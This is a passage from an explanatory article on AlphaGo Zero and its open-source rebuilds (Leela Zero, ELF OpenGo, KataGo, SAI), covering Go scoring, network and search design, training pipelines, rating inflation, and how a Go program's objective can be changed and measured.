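# Open-source reimplementations of AlphaGo Zero as testbeds for studying AI objectives: Leela Zero, SAI and 9x9 Go

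## Go, its scoring, and how AlphaGo Zero learned to play (2017)

AlphaGo Zero is a computer program that plays the board game Go. DeepMind, a London artificial intelligence company owned by Google, described it in October 2017. The program started with random moves and improved through self-play, training on games it played against itself. It became far stronger than the best human players without studying any human games. DeepMind published the method but neither the code nor the trained network, so volunteers and academics rebuilt the system as open-source software, beginning with Leela Zero. Anyone can alter the rebuilt programs, and researchers have used them to study how an AI system's behaviour changes when its designers give it a different objective. Some have trained programs to win by many points rather than just to win. Others have looked for situations in which programs much stronger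 than any human still fail.

Go suits this work because each game has both a winner and a winning margin in points that anyone can count. A program can pursue the win, the margin or some mixture of the two, and researchers can measure the drawbacks of each choice.

### The rules

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid, and Black starts. The standard board is a grid of 19 by 19 lines, so it has 361 points. The American Go Association's *AGA Concise Rules of Go* (1991) name 13x13 and 9x9 as the most common smaller boards. A 9x9 board has 81 points, so games on it are short and experiments need far less computation. A stone never moves once placed, but the opponent can capture it.

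A stone's liberties are the empty points next to it along the lines, so a lone stone in the middle of the board has four. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a string and share their liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an opposing string captures it, and all its stones come off the board. A group that encloses two separate holes, or "eyes", is permanently safe, because the opponent would have to fill both at once. A group that can neither make two eyes nor connect to a safe group is dead, meaning its owner cannot save it even if its stones are still on the board. Players may not recreate an earlier position of the whole board, which prevents endless cycles of capture and recapture.

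A player may pass instead of moving, and two passes in a row end the game. Tromp and Taylor, in *The game of Go*, use area scoring, which gives each player one point for every stone they have on the board and one for every empty point that connects only to their stones. Territory scoring, the Japanese custom, counts captured stones instead of stones on the board and gives almost the same result. Because Black moves first, which is an advantage, White receives compensation points called komi, usually including a half point to prevent ties.

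Suppose a 9x9 game ends with 45 points for Black and 36 for White, and the komi is 7.5. White's total is 43.5, so Black wins by 1.5. If one of Black's points had gone to White instead, the count would have been 44 to 37 and White would have won by half a point. Each point that changes hands therefore moves the margin by two. A win by 1.5 points counts the same as a win by 40, so a strong player who is ahead will often give up a few points to remove the last risk of losing. A player who sees no hope may resign, in which case the game has a winner but no margin.

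### Scoring by agreement and scoring by program

People rarely play a game out to the end. In *Building AlphaGo from scratch*, a 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast lecture, the engineer Eric Jang explains that one player instead proposes that the game is over, the other agrees, and they settle whose stones are whose. If they disagree, they play on. This procedure relies on both players being able to see that a group is dead. Under the American Go Association's rules, if the players reach no agreement and both pass twice in succession, any stones still on the board count as alive.

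Tromp-Taylor scoring, which takes its name from John Tromp and Bill Taylor, makes that fallback the main rule. It treats every stone left on the board as alive, so a short program can compute the score of any position with no judgement about life and death. (Tromp and Taylor do allow human players to remove dead stones by agreement, as a practical shortcut.)

The difference can reverse a result. In the 45–36 position, Black's 45 points might include an enclosure of twelve points, with two dead White stones among ten connected empty points. Two people would agree that the White stones are lost and give Black all twelve points. If the game stops there under Tromp-Taylor scoring, the two stones count for White, and the ten empty points count for nobody because they connect to both colours. Black drops to 33, White rises to 38, and with komi White wins by 12.5. To avoid this, Black has to capture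 the two stones before passing. The extra moves don't lower Black's score under area scoring, because a Black stone inside Black's own area is worth one point, the same as the empty intersection it covers.

A program trained on Tromp-Taylor scores plays the endgame slightly differently from people, and its training can lead to odd play in human games. In *AutoGo*, his rebuild of AlphaGo Zero, Jang reports that his best model misjudges life and death, which he attributes to Tromp-Taylor training.

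### What AlphaGo Zero changed

In *Learning to Play*, a textbook on reinforcement learning in games, Plaat (2026) writes that Go programs had been stuck at strong amateur level for years and that experts thought top human play was at least a decade away. Then in March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, four games to one.

That first AlphaGo used two neural networks. One learned to predict the moves of human experts and then improved through self-play, and the other learned to predict the winner. During a game, the program combined both with "rollouts", fast simulated games that it played to the end to see who won. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) removed the human games, the rollouts and the hand-made descriptions of the board, and merged the two networks into one.

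AlphaGo Zero still had some knowledge built in, which Silver and colleagues list. The program has the complete rules, its network's shape matches the board's grid, and its training uses the fact that a rotated or mirrored position is equivalent to the original. The program also scores its training games by Tromp-Taylor rules, because human scoring is not well defined when a game stops before the borders are settled. For matches against other programs, the team used Chinese rules, another form of area scoring, with a komi of 7.5.

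### The network

The network's input is a stack of 17 grids, or planes, each 19 by 19 and filled with ones and zeros. Eight planes mark the stones of the player to move, in the current position and the seven before it. Eight more do the same for the opponent. The last plane is all ones if Black is to move and all zeros if White is. The input includes the history because the rule against repetition can make a move illegal, and this cannot be determined from the current position alone. It includes the colour plane because komi favours White. No plane encodes the size of the komi, so the network cannot adjust its estimates if the komi changes.

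These planes pass through a deep convolutional network, a type engineers first developed to recognise images. Each layer slides 256 small filters, three points by three, across the board to detect local patterns. Later layers combine those patterns over larger distances. The layers are grouped into residual blocks, in which a shortcut adds the block's input back to its output. Each block then only has to learn a correction to its input, which makes very deep networks easier to train. DeepMind built one version with 20 blocks and another with 40.

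The network has two outputs. The policy assigns a probability to each of 362 options, the 361 points and the pass. The value is a number v between −1 and +1 that estimates how the game will end for the player to move. Adding one to v and dividing by two converts it to a chance of winning, so a value of 0.2 corresponds to 60 per cent.

### The search

The network alone can choose a move by taking the one with the highest probability. AlphaGo Zero does much better by looking ahead with a tree search (MCTS, for Monte Carlo tree search). The tree starts at the current position and grows by one position at a time. For each position s in the tree and each legal move a, the program stores four numbers:

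- P(s, a), the probability that the policy gave the move;
- N(s, a), the number of visits, meaning how often the search has tried the move;
- W(s, a), the sum of the values found after trying it;
- Q(s, a), the average of those values, W divided by N.

Each pass through the tree begins at the current position and repeatedly takes the move with the largest sum

Q(s, a) + U(s, a), where U(s, a) = c_puct × P(s, a) × √(Σ_b N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a)).

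The sum under the root is over all legal moves b in position s, so it equals the total number of visits to those moves. The constant c_puct sets how much weight U gets against Q. Q is higher for moves that have turned out well so far. U is higher for moves that the policy rates highly and that the search has rarely tried. It shrinks as a move is visited more, since the denominator grows faster than the root above it. The search therefore depends largely on the policy early on and more on the average results in Q later.

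When a pass reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the network evaluates it once. Each move from the new position starts with no visits and the probability the policy gives it. The search then carries the value v back up the path. At each move, it adds one to N and v to W, and sets Q to the new average. The sign of v changes at each level because what is good for one player is bad for the other.

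To illustrate this balance with invented numbers, suppose that only three moves are possible, the search has made 16 visits, and c_puct is 1. The square root of 16 is 4, so the second term for move A is 0.50 × 4 / 11, or about 0.18.

| Move | P | N | Q | U | Q + U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 10 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| B | 0.30 | 5 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| C | 0.20 | 1 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

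The next pass takes B. Suppose it finds a strong reply and returns a value of −0.36 for the player choosing. B's total falls from 1.20 to 0.84 over six visits, and its average from 0.24 to 0.14. Recalculated with 17 visits, the sums are 0.39 for A, 0.32 for B and 0.41 for C. The following pass therefore goes to C, which has the lowest average of the three but has been tried only once.

AlphaGo Zero made 1,600 such passes for every move of self-play, in about 0.4 seconds. It then chose its move by visit count rather than average value. A high average can rest on one lucky evaluation, but a move collects many visits only if its average stays high as the search looks deeper. For the first 30 moves of a training game, the program drew its move at random in proportion to the visits, so that the games would differ. After that, it always played the most visited move. To keep the search from ignoring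 moves to which the policy gave low probabilities, the designers also mixed random noise into the probabilities at the current position, with a weight of one quarter.

### What the network learns from

Every position in a self-play game yields one training example with two targets. The policy's target is π, the share of visits that each move received in the search. The value's target is z, which is +1 if the player to move in that position won the game and −1 if she lost.

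In the example above, if the search stopped after 17 visits, π would be 0.59 for A, 0.35 for B and 0.06 for C, compared with the policy's original 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. Training moves the policy towards those shares, so the network learns to find in one evaluation part of what the search needed many evaluations to find. The next search starts from the better policy and produces better targets. Silver and colleagues describe this as a form of policy iteration, a classic method that alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it.

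Training adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce the loss

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖².

The first term is the squared error of the value. The second term is the cross-entropy, the sum of −π log p over all moves, which is smallest when the policy p equals the search shares π. The third term penalizes large parameters to reduce overfitting, and its weight c is 0.0001. If the value for the example position was 0.1 and the player went on to win, the first term is 0.9², or 0.81. The second term is 0.93. It would fall to 0.85 if the policy matched π exactly, but it cannot reach zero because the search spread its visits over several moves.

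Over many games, the squared error pushes v towards the average result. If players win 60 per cent of the games that pass through positions of a certain kind, the best value for those positions is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−1) = 0.2. This makes v an estimate of the chance of winning. The formula does not include the margin of victory, so wins by half a point and by fifty points both give z = +1, and a move that loses ten points without endangering the win does not change the target. One of the self-play games that Silver and colleagues print, from 70 hours into training, ends in a half-point win for White.

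### The training loop

Three processes ran in parallel. The first generated games with the best network so far, in batches of 25,000. The second trained the newest network on positions drawn at random from the latest 500,000 games, 2,048 positions at a time. The third matched the newest network against the current best over 400 games after every 1,000 training steps, and used the newest network to generate games only if it won more than 55 per cent of them. Later projects call this third process gating.

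To save computation, the program resigned training games that it evaluated as clearly lost. But if the network wrongly evaluated a kind of position as hopeless, resigning would prevent training from correcting the error. DeepMind therefore played a tenth of the games to the end and used them to set the resignation threshold so that fewer than 5 per cent of resigned games were winnable. A resigned game still has a winner, and this loss function used no other information about the game's result.

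### Results in 2017

The first run used the 20-block network and lasted about three days, with 4.9 million games and 700,000 training steps. According to Silver and colleagues, after 36 hours the program overtook the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version 100 games to 0, with two hours of thinking time per player. It played on one machine with four of Google's TPU chips, while its opponent used 48.

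AlphaGo Zero learned Go in a different order from people. After three hours of training, it focused on capturing stones, like a human beginner. By 19 hours, its games showed the basics of life and death and of territory. It learned ladders only much later, although these long zigzag chases are among the first things human players learn.

The team also trained an identical network on human games. It predicted 54 per cent of professionals' moves correctly, against 49 per cent for the self-taught network, but the self-taught program was beating it within the first day. Accuracy at predicting expert moves was therefore a poor guide to strength. The new architecture also helped, with residual blocks adding over 600 Elo points and the combination of policy and value in one network adding about 600 more.

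Elo ratings express strength through differences. If players a and b have ratings e(a) and e(b), then

probability that a beats b = 1 / (1 + 10^((e(b) − e(a)) / 400)).

A lead of 400 Elo points means odds of ten to one, and a lead of 200 means winning about three games in four. (Silver and colleagues print the formula with the exponential function instead of a power of ten, but their figure of 75 per cent for 200 points fits only the power of ten.) Later researchers have found problems with using Elo to measure programs that train against themselves.

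A second run trained the 40-block network for about 40 days, with 29 million games and 3.1 million training steps. In a tournament at five seconds per move, this version of AlphaGo Zero rated 5,185. AlphaGo Master, which had first learned from human games and had beaten top professionals 60–0 online, rated 4,858, and the version that beat Lee Sedol rated 3,739. AlphaGo Zero's 327-point lead over AlphaGo Master corresponds to an expected win rate of about 87 per cent, and it won 89 of 100 games in a separate match between the two with longer thinking time. Without search, the same network rated 3,055, more than 2,000 points lower and slightly below the AlphaGo of 2015.

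### What DeepMind published and what it withheld

In *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) announced the program on 18 October 2017 and offered the paper and a collection of its games for download. DeepMind did not release the source code or the trained weights, the millions of numbers that make up the finished network. *Reproducibility via Crowdsourced Reverse Engineering* (2019), a study of attempts to replicate DeepMind's game programs, judged that the published details were enough to build a similar system, given some assumptions. One missing detail is the value of c_puct, a search setting that DeepMind tuned automatically and did not publish.

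The weights were harder to replace. The paper does not state how much hardware generated the self-play games, so outsiders have had to estimate the total. Jang's tutorial for his project, also titled *AutoGo*, uses a rough figure of 464,000 GPU or TPU hours. *Leela Zero*'s developers warned users that recomputing the weights would take about 1,700 years on commodity hardware.

DeepMind later released a reimplementation of AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero that also plays chess and the Japanese game shogi, in its OpenSpiel library. Birchfield pointed to this code in a computer chess forum post, *Deepmind releases AlphaZero code*. The original AlphaZero program was still not public in February 2026, according to *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which had to use a third-party version for comparison in its 9x9 Go experiments.

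## Rebuilding AlphaGo Zero in the open (2017–2026)

Gian-Carlo Pascutto, a Belgian programmer, released Leela Zero on 25 October 2017, one week after DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero. He had already written Deep Sjeng, a chess program that won two world championships, and a Go program called Leela. Leela Zero did not use the strong players' games that Leela had learned from, or Leela's hand-written rules of thumb. In the European Go Federation's interview *Gian-Carlo Pascutto* (2018), he said he wanted to find out whether DeepMind's results were reproducible and whether a distributed effort could replicate its method. He had last played Go almost 20 years earlier, at about beginner level.

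The first version had no trained network, so it could not yet play. Training one at DeepMind's scale was far beyond any single computer, so Pascutto asked the public to share the work.

### Training on volunteers' computers

Volunteers joined the project from 10 November 2017. Each ran a small client program, AutoGTP, which fetched the current best network from a central server, generated self-play games with it and uploaded each game when it ended. The project trained new networks on the pooled games. When a new network passed a test match against the current best, the server sent it to the clients for further self-play.

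According to the Leela Zero documentation, the training data contains the recent board positions, the player to move, the search probabilities and the winner. It does not include the winning margin, so training a network on points requires changing the data as well as the loss function.

Pascutto expected about ten enthusiasts to run the client and generally had more than 500. On 21 November 2017, a contributor to the forum thread *Leela Zero + AutoGTP for Windows released* reported 288 clients producing 2,383 games an hour, or about 57,000 a day. AlphaGo Zero had played 29 million games in its 40-day run, or about 725,000 a day. At the volunteers' rate, that many games would have taken roughly 500 days, even though their networks at the time were much smaller and faster to run than DeepMind's. Another contributor to the thread estimated that renting the necessary machines from Amazon would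 cost about $1.2 million.

Pascutto made his own comparison with AlphaZero in SHINE's *Belgian reinvents Leela Zero and upsets Chinese professionals as go gets overhaul*, a news report on the project's first months. He assumed AlphaZero used 5,000 special chips, each equivalent to about four high-end graphics cards, and concluded that the volunteer effort was probably several hundred times slower. Even so, after four months Leela Zero had beaten strong professionals on the Chinese platform Yike Weiqi, though it made some amateurish mistakes in those games.

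### Starting with a tiny network

Leela Zero's first network had one residual block and eight filters per layer, while DeepMind's had 20 or 40 blocks and 256 filters. Pascutto treated the early months as a test of the system. According to an early version of the Leela Zero FAQ, a 20-block network would need 13 times as much computation and would probably improve more slowly at first, so he thought it unwise to start one before the setup had been shown to work. The computation a network needs grows with the number of blocks and the square of the number of filters, so the figure of 13 fits a comparison with a network of 6 blocks and 128 filters (20/6 × (256/128)² ≈ 13.3), the size that the documentation uses as its training example.

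The project then moved to larger networks as progress slowed, although a larger network evaluates fewer positions in the same time. A contributor to the forum thread *Leela Zero* suggested that this was why the project adopted a network of 15 blocks and 192 filters before one of 20 blocks and 256 filters. The 20-block network was much stronger than the old 10-block networks at an equal number of visits, but not at equal time. Leela Zero eventually reached DeepMind's largest size, and its last network, from February 2021, has 40 blocks, 256 filters and about 47 million parameters.

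Other settings were guesses, including the number of visits per self-play move. DeepMind reported using 1,600 but did not explain why. Pascutto reasoned that an untrained policy spreads its probability almost evenly, so the search spends its first 360 or so visits trying each move once. Looking further ahead on even a few moves would then take two or three times as many visits. An experimenter on a 7x7 board had also reported gains late in training from raising the number from 1,000 to 2,000. But doubling the visits halves the number of games. The project set 1,600 in December 2017, and its FAQ gives 3,200. Pascutto called the number a "best guess" and noted that finding the best value would require rerunning the whole experiment several times.

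Leela Zero also corrected a small asymmetry in DeepMind's design. At the edge of the board, a three-by-three filter extends past the last line, and the software fills the missing points with zeros. AlphaGo Zero's colour plane is all ones when Black is to move, so the edge appears as a change from one to zero, but this change disappears when White is to move because the plane is then all zeros. Leela Zero adds an eighteenth plane with the opposite values, which gives the network the same information about the edge for both colours.

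### Bugs and misleading games

In self-play, a bug in the playing program also affects the training data. Leela Zero's *Releases* record several such bugs in the first six weeks. Version 0.2, on 30 October, corrected the order of the input planes and a tendency to pass too early. Version 0.6, on 21 November, fixed an error that had weakened endgame play. Version 0.8, on 7 December, fixed an error in the multi-threaded search that mainly weakened White. Errors that weaken one colour more than the other are a particular problem for a program that learns from wins and losses. If White loses more often because of a bug, the value output will learn to rate White's positions too low.

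Some valid self-play games looked like errors. Volunteers noticed games that ended after a few moves with a win for White. The Leela Zero FAQ explains that random noise in move selection sometimes made Black pass at the start, and White could then pass too and win by the 7.5 points of komi. In other early games, large dead groups counted for their owner under Tromp-Taylor scoring because the network had not yet learned to capture them before passing.

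Resignation created a further risk. Leela Zero played every game to the end for its first weeks, then allowed resignation in a share of games from version 0.7. Facebook's researchers later ran into a problem with resignation in their own rebuild, ELF OpenGo. Early in training, its network overestimated White's chances, so Black resigned prematurely. Those games went into the data as White wins, which seemed to confirm the estimate, and the value error dipped. A falling training error therefore didn't prove that the network was judging positions better.

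### Gating and inflated ratings

Leela Zero kept AlphaGo Zero's threshold for promoting a network, a 55 per cent win rate, which corresponds to a gain of 35 Elo points. It replaced the fixed 400-game match with a sequential test, which checks the running score and stops the match once one side's advantage is clear with 95 per cent confidence. A weak candidate could fail after a few dozen games, which saved computing time.

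The true gains were often much smaller. In June 2019, a post in the forum thread *LZ's progression* reported that extensive tests had found about 5 Elo points of real improvement per network since network 174. An entry from that August helps to explain the gap. One candidate passed with 390 wins to 318, or 55.08 per cent. Another 215 games split 108 to 107, which lowered its score to 53.95 per cent after 923 games, and the server then listed it as a failure. Over 708 games, the standard error of a win rate is about 1.9 percentage points, so the match was too short to distinguish a 54 per cent candidate from a 55 per cent one. A project that tests many candidates and keeps those above a threshold will therefore promote some that passed by luck.

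Leela Zero's published rating added up these small victories and reached about 13,400 after 11.4 million games. AlphaGo Zero's best rating was 5,185, but the two scales can't be compared. A contributor to *What is the Elo scale used by Leela Zero?* used ELF OpenGo as a fixed opponent to show the inflation. In his example, ELF beat network 144, rated 11,300, in 85 per cent of games, which put ELF about 300 points higher, at 11,600. Six networks later, Leela Zero's rating had climbed to 11,530. ELF should then have won about 60 per cent of games, but it won 80 per cent. Measured against ELF, the six networks had gained about 60 points instead of 230.

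Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *ELF OpenGo*, give two reasons for this inflation in self-play ratings. A network's rating rises whenever it beats its immediate predecessor, even if it has become worse against older versions. The final rating also tends to be higher when more intermediate versions are compared. The researchers also computed a rating from a tournament in which every saved version played every other one. This rating showed a decline in strength between training steps 300,000 and 400,000 that did not appear in the ordinary self-play rating.

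Some developers concluded that gating was unnecessary. Leela Chess Zero, a chess program another team built from Leela Zero's code, promoted each new network unless it was more than 50 Elo points weaker. This test would still reject a seriously faulty network. In *Promoting up to -50 ELO matches now* (2018), one of its contributors argued that a network should use what it has just learned in its games as directly as possible, so that it escapes bad habits sooner. DeepMind's AlphaZero had already used the newest network at once, and ELF OpenGo followed it.

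### What "no human knowledge" covers

Leela Zero's slogan was "no human provided knowledge", meaning that its self-play training used no human games and no programmed advice about good moves. The developers did write heuristics for passing, but according to the final release notes from April 2019, they switched these off in self-play. The project also offered a weaker network trained on human games for people who preferred a more human style.

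People still made many of the design decisions. They set the komi at 7.5 and chose the scoring method, the network's shape, the number of visits, the amount of noise, the resignation rule and the gating threshold. They also chose to copy AlphaGo Zero's objective, which ignores the margin of victory. Self-play could not have shown whether Go players would have preferred a different objective.

The developers chose the training games too. After Facebook released ELF OpenGo in 2018, Leela Zero added ELF's self-play games to its own data. The forum's *Leela Zero progress thread* also describes a strong 40-block network trained on both sets of games. That network's games then helped to improve the 20-block series. The added games were not human games, but they made Leela Zero a weaker test of reproducibility. Its later strength came partly from a program that Facebook had trained on 2,000 GPUs,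 so it does not show what the volunteers' own games would have achieved. The early networks are better evidence of reproducibility because they had beaten professionals before ELF appeared.

The central server shut down on 15 February 2021, and the website now directs visitors to KataGo and SAI. Pascutto had put the networks and game data in the public domain and released the code under a free licence, so others could continue from any point in the run.

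### ELF OpenGo (2018–2019)

Facebook AI Research built ELF OpenGo as a faithful copy of AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, and it had far more computing power than the volunteers. Its researchers compared the settings of the three systems:

| Setting | AlphaGo Zero | AlphaZero | ELF OpenGo |
|---|---|---|---|
| c_puct | Not published | Not published | 1.5 |
| Visits per self-play move | 1,600 | 800 | 1,600 |
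| Recent games kept for training | 500,000 | Not published | 500,000 |
| Positions per training step | 2,048 | 4,096 | 2,048 |
| Self-play hardware | Not published | 5,000 TPUs | 2,000 GPUs |
| Training hardware | 64 GPUs | 64 TPUs | 8 GPUs |
| Gating | 55% win rate | None | None |

The main run trained a 20-block network for 1.5 million steps on about 20 million self-play games. Tian and colleagues state in their introduction that the network was superhuman after 9 days on 2,000 GPUs, and later that the complete run took about 16 days. They published the code, the networks and all 20 million games. On 13 February, Facebook AI Research (2019) also announced a Windows version of the program and an archive of its analysis of 87,000 professional games.

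ELF OpenGo is best known for beating four professionals 20–0. All four ranked in the world's top 30, and they included Kim Ji-seok, then third, and Shin Jin-seo, then fifth. Each played five games without a time limit, while the program had 50 seconds per move on a single GPU, enough for about 80,000 visits. The players were paid, with a substantial bonus for winning. The result leaves little doubt that the program was stronger, although a program with a true win rate of only 86 per cent would still win 20 games in a row about one time in twenty.

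A prototype from April 2018 played those games. Nobody can reproduce it because the team changed the code during training. The network from the documented run never played the professionals. The claim that it is superhuman is based on matches against the prototype, which suggest that it is about 150 Elo points stronger. The prototype also beat the 25 April 2018 network of Leela Zero, then the strongest open-source Go program, by 980 games to 18, a difference of roughly 700 Elo points.

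The team saved networks throughout the run, so they could study how the program learned. Its strength against the prototype fluctuated widely from one saved network to the next, even after the team made each training step smaller by reducing the learning rate. Anyone who compares two training methods by their final networks alone may therefore be measuring a chance fluctuation.

Another unexpected result was that ELF OpenGo learned good middle-game and endgame moves at almost the same rate. In simple forms of reinforcement learning, which store a separate value for every position, knowledge spreads backwards from the end of the game, so the program learns late moves first. ELF OpenGo probably differed because a neural network applies what it learns from one position to many similar ones.

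Ladders remained a weakness because a single stone many moves away can decide whether the chase works. Tian and colleagues found that the program learned such moves slowly and never fully mastered them, even at superhuman strength. It could therefore make errors that a human club player would avoid. During the games against professionals, its estimated chance of winning sometimes dropped suddenly after it misread a ladder, but the humans could not keep the advantage. Leela Zero's users reported the same problem in its 40-block networks.

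Tian and colleagues also tested how much the program still depended on search. Doubling the search visits added about 200 Elo points even for the final network. They took this as a sign that the network's size limited its strength, since search kept finding improvements that the 20-block network had not learned.

### KataGo's cheaper training (2019–2026)

David Wu, who worked at the trading firm Jane Street, designed KataGo to reach this level with much less computation. Its main run in 2019 took 19 days on fewer than 30 GPUs, or less than 570 GPU-days, and produced a network stronger than ELF OpenGo's. ELF's complete run used 2,000 GPUs for 16 days, or about 32,000 GPU-days, which is more than 50 times as much. Jang puts the reduction at a factor of 40.

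KataGo used less compute partly because its network grew during the run. The network started with 6 blocks and 96 filters, moved to 10 blocks after about 18 hours and to 15 after less than two days, and reached the full 20 blocks and 256 filters after about seven and a half days. The starting network takes roughly a twenty-fourth as much compute to run as the final one. Each larger network trained in the background on the same games and replaced the current one once its average error was as low.

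Wu also changed how KataGo divided its search among moves. The policy learns better from searches with more visits per move, but the value learns from game results and needs more games, since each game has only one result. KataGo therefore searched only about a quarter of its moves thoroughly and trained the policy on those. It played the rest quickly, which finished more games for the same computation. A related change made the search examine unlikely moves a minimum number of times, then removed those extra visits from the policy's target, so that the program could explore bad moves without learning to play them.

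Other changes gave the network more information from each game. From a game's result, AlphaGo Zero learned only who had won, which is little feedback for 200 or more moves. KataGo also learned to predict which player would own each point at the end, the final score, and the opponent's next move. If a player loses because one group dies, predicting ownership helps the network locate the loss. Wu also added layers that combine information from the whole board, so that the network could connect distant events without passing information through many small filters. In shorter test runs, removing any one of these improvements raised the computation needed to reach the same strength by 25 to 65 per cent.

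KataGo departs from the "zero" principle most clearly in its input. Wu wrote code that identifies liberties, groups that cannot be captured and stones caught in ladders, and gave the results to the network. AlphaGo Zero had to learn all of this. Predicting ownership and score is also specific to Go, though it requires only the rules and the finished game. The whole-board layers, the gradual growth of the network and the changes to the search would suit many other board games. KataGo used no human games in this run, so it is still self-taught, but it is weaker evidence of what a program can learn from the rules alone.

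According to Jane Street's *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, KataGo made some early parts of training almost 100 times more efficient. Anyone with a few GPUs could train a network from random play to the level of a good amateur on the full board in a day or two. One network could also play on many board sizes with only a minor loss of strength. KataGo included the score as a secondary objective, which sped up learning and made its play in handicap games more sensible.

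Later runs improved KataGo's networks further. The third lasted five months and added Japanese rules and more accurate score estimates. The project reports that a fast 10-block network from this run is nearly as strong as Leela Zero's network 150, and that a 15-block one is almost as strong as the 20-block second version of ELF. Since then, the project has asked volunteers to generate games, as Leela Zero did.

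### Small boards

Researchers with less hardware often use a 9x9 board, on which each evaluation takes less than a quarter of the computation needed on 19x19. Leela Zero's design does not transfer between board sizes automatically, because its policy has a fixed number of outputs, and a 9x9 board needs 82 instead of 362. Programmers have made separate versions, including leelaz-ninenine and SAI. SAI also lets the komi vary, but users must compile it with different settings to play on 9x9.

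Ti-Rong Wu and colleagues built MiniZero (2023) to compare AlphaZero, MuZero and a "Gumbel" variant of each under the same conditions, on 9x9 Go, the board game Othello and 57 Atari video games. MuZero is a DeepMind self-play algorithm whose search uses a learned model of the game instead of the actual rules. The Gumbel variants change how the search selects moves so that even a few visits can improve the policy. On both board games, more visits generally produced stronger players, but whether AlphaZero or MuZero did better depended on the game. The team also got better results by starting with few visits and increasing them during training, because early networks evaluate positions so badly that deep searches help little.

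Training on small boards can also prepare a network for the full board. In his Dwarkesh Podcast lecture, Jang recommends starting with about 50,000 random games on a small board. Random play there produces positions that resemble finished games, so the value output quickly learns to predict who has won. He found that training on 9x9 and 19x19 together shortened the first phase of learning on the large board.

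### Rebuilding with AI coding tools (2026)

KataGo is the most active of these projects. In April 2026, the KataGo training site still had instructions for volunteers who wanted to contribute games. SAI's documentation describes a run on computers at Chieti-Pescara University but gives no date. Leela Zero has had no release since 2019, although Debian, a free operating system, still packages it.

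Jang built his version, AutoGo, largely by directing Anthropic's Claude models. He described an experiment in words, and the model wrote the code, ran it on rented GPUs and reported the results. The cloud company Prime Intellect donated about $10,000 worth of computing. Jang spent roughly $4,000 on exploratory work and $3,000 on the final run, and used some of the rest to host the program online.

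These figures are not the cost of repeating AlphaGo Zero, because the program that Jang put online learned by playing against KataGo's networks, with the aim of beating them. When he recorded the lecture in spring 2026, he was still checking whether his code could reach a similar level from random play. DeepMind had no strong opponent to learn from in 2017, and Jang points out that being first always costs far more than catching up. A player that trains against one opponent may also learn to exploit that opponent's mistakes, so the program's results against KataGo could overstate its general strength.

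Jang's experience suggests that some of the older engineering is no longer necessary. A simple loop that alternates between collecting games and training worked well enough to replace the parallel processes of 2017. Several of KataGo's additional training targets made little difference when the network started from strong play. Jang described these conclusions as preliminary, and they come from only one project.

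The Claude models Jang used, Opus 4.6 and 4.7, were good at tuning settings and running experiments he had specified. They were worse at recognising when a line of research had stopped being useful, and he often had to find infrastructure bugs himself by asking the right question. He expected that stronger models might remove these limits. One error in his search code had given the network faulty training labels, and he had already begun looking in the results for general laws relating computation to playing strength.

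## What can be changed and measured in these programs

In Leela Zero and its relatives, separate pieces of code score a game, train the network, run the search and pick the move. A researcher can alter one piece, leave the others alone, and have the old and new versions play each other a few hundred times. But "the objective" of such a program is not a single setting. Its designers' choices about what counts as a good result enter in six places:

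- the scoring rule, including the komi, which determines who won a finished game and by how much;
- the training target, which is the win or loss in AlphaGo Zero but could be the score difference;
- the value that the search averages, which a program can compute from the network's output in different ways without retraining;
- the final choice of move, which in AlphaGo Zero and Leela Zero is the most visited move, not the one with the highest average;
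- the resignation rule, which ends a game early and leaves its margin unknown;
- the gating test, which promotes a new network for winning a match.

Half a point of komi can affect how a network trains. On a 7x7 board, perfect play gives Black a lead of 9 points, so a komi of 9 produces a draw. In *SAI, a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays Go*, Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2018) chose 9.5 to avoid draws, which meant that White could always win. Once a network played White almost perfectly, its play as Black typically got worse at random, because training continued to search for tricks that would win a lost game. The team therefore had to judge its networks by their games as White.

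The training target and the gating test can favour different networks. *Leela Zero Score* (Pasqualini, Morandin and colleagues, 2022) trained a 9x9 network to predict the score difference, but promoted a new network only if it won at least 55 per cent of 400 games against the current best. Suppose a candidate wins 60 per cent of its games by 1.5 points and loses the rest by 20.5. Its average margin is 0.6 × 1.5 − 0.4 × 20.5 = −7.3 points, so it passes the test despite being clearly worse by the measure used in training. A candidate that won 40 per cent of its games by 20.5 points and lost the rest by 1.5 would average +7.3 points and fail. The team knew about the mismatch and wanted a network that was good at winning by maximising its score.

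Changing the target also required other changes to the program. Leela Zero's code has a shortcut that stops play once a player can win by passing, but a program meant to score more points should play on while there are points to gain. Pasqualini and colleagues therefore had to remove this shortcut, and they also removed the resignation threshold. Any comparison between their program and an ordinary one measures the combined effect of all these changes.

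### Three meanings of "objective"

People also use the word "objective" for three different things: what training rewards, what the search maximises, and what an observer would infer from the program's behaviour. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), a paper on AI systems that learn to pursue goals of their own, makes a similar distinction. Its "base objective" is what training selects for. Its "mesa-objective" is what a learned system actively uses, if that system is itself an optimiser. Its "behavioral objective" is what an ideal observer would recover from the system's actions, a loose sense in which even an object that optimises nothing, such as a brick, has an objective.

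The match with Go programs is imperfect, because programmers wrote AlphaGo Zero's search and only the policy and value that guide it are learned. But the objective used in training, the one the search maximises and the one an observer infers from play can still differ. Leela Zero's training rewards winning. Its search maximises the network's estimate of the chance of winning, which may be wrong, for instance about a ladder. An observer who sees the program give up points while ahead might conclude that it prefers close games. To rule this out, the observer would have to watch games in which the program is behind, where it takes large risks instead of settling for a narrow loss.

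The search also affects what the network learns. *When Search Teaches Style* (2025) describes an experiment to test whether altering the search during AlphaZero's self-play changes the trained network's behaviour. The altered search can affect the network only by changing the visit shares that the policy learns to copy and the positions that come up in the games. A researcher can avoid both effects by modifying the search only after training has finished.

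### Is AlphaGo a utility maximiser?

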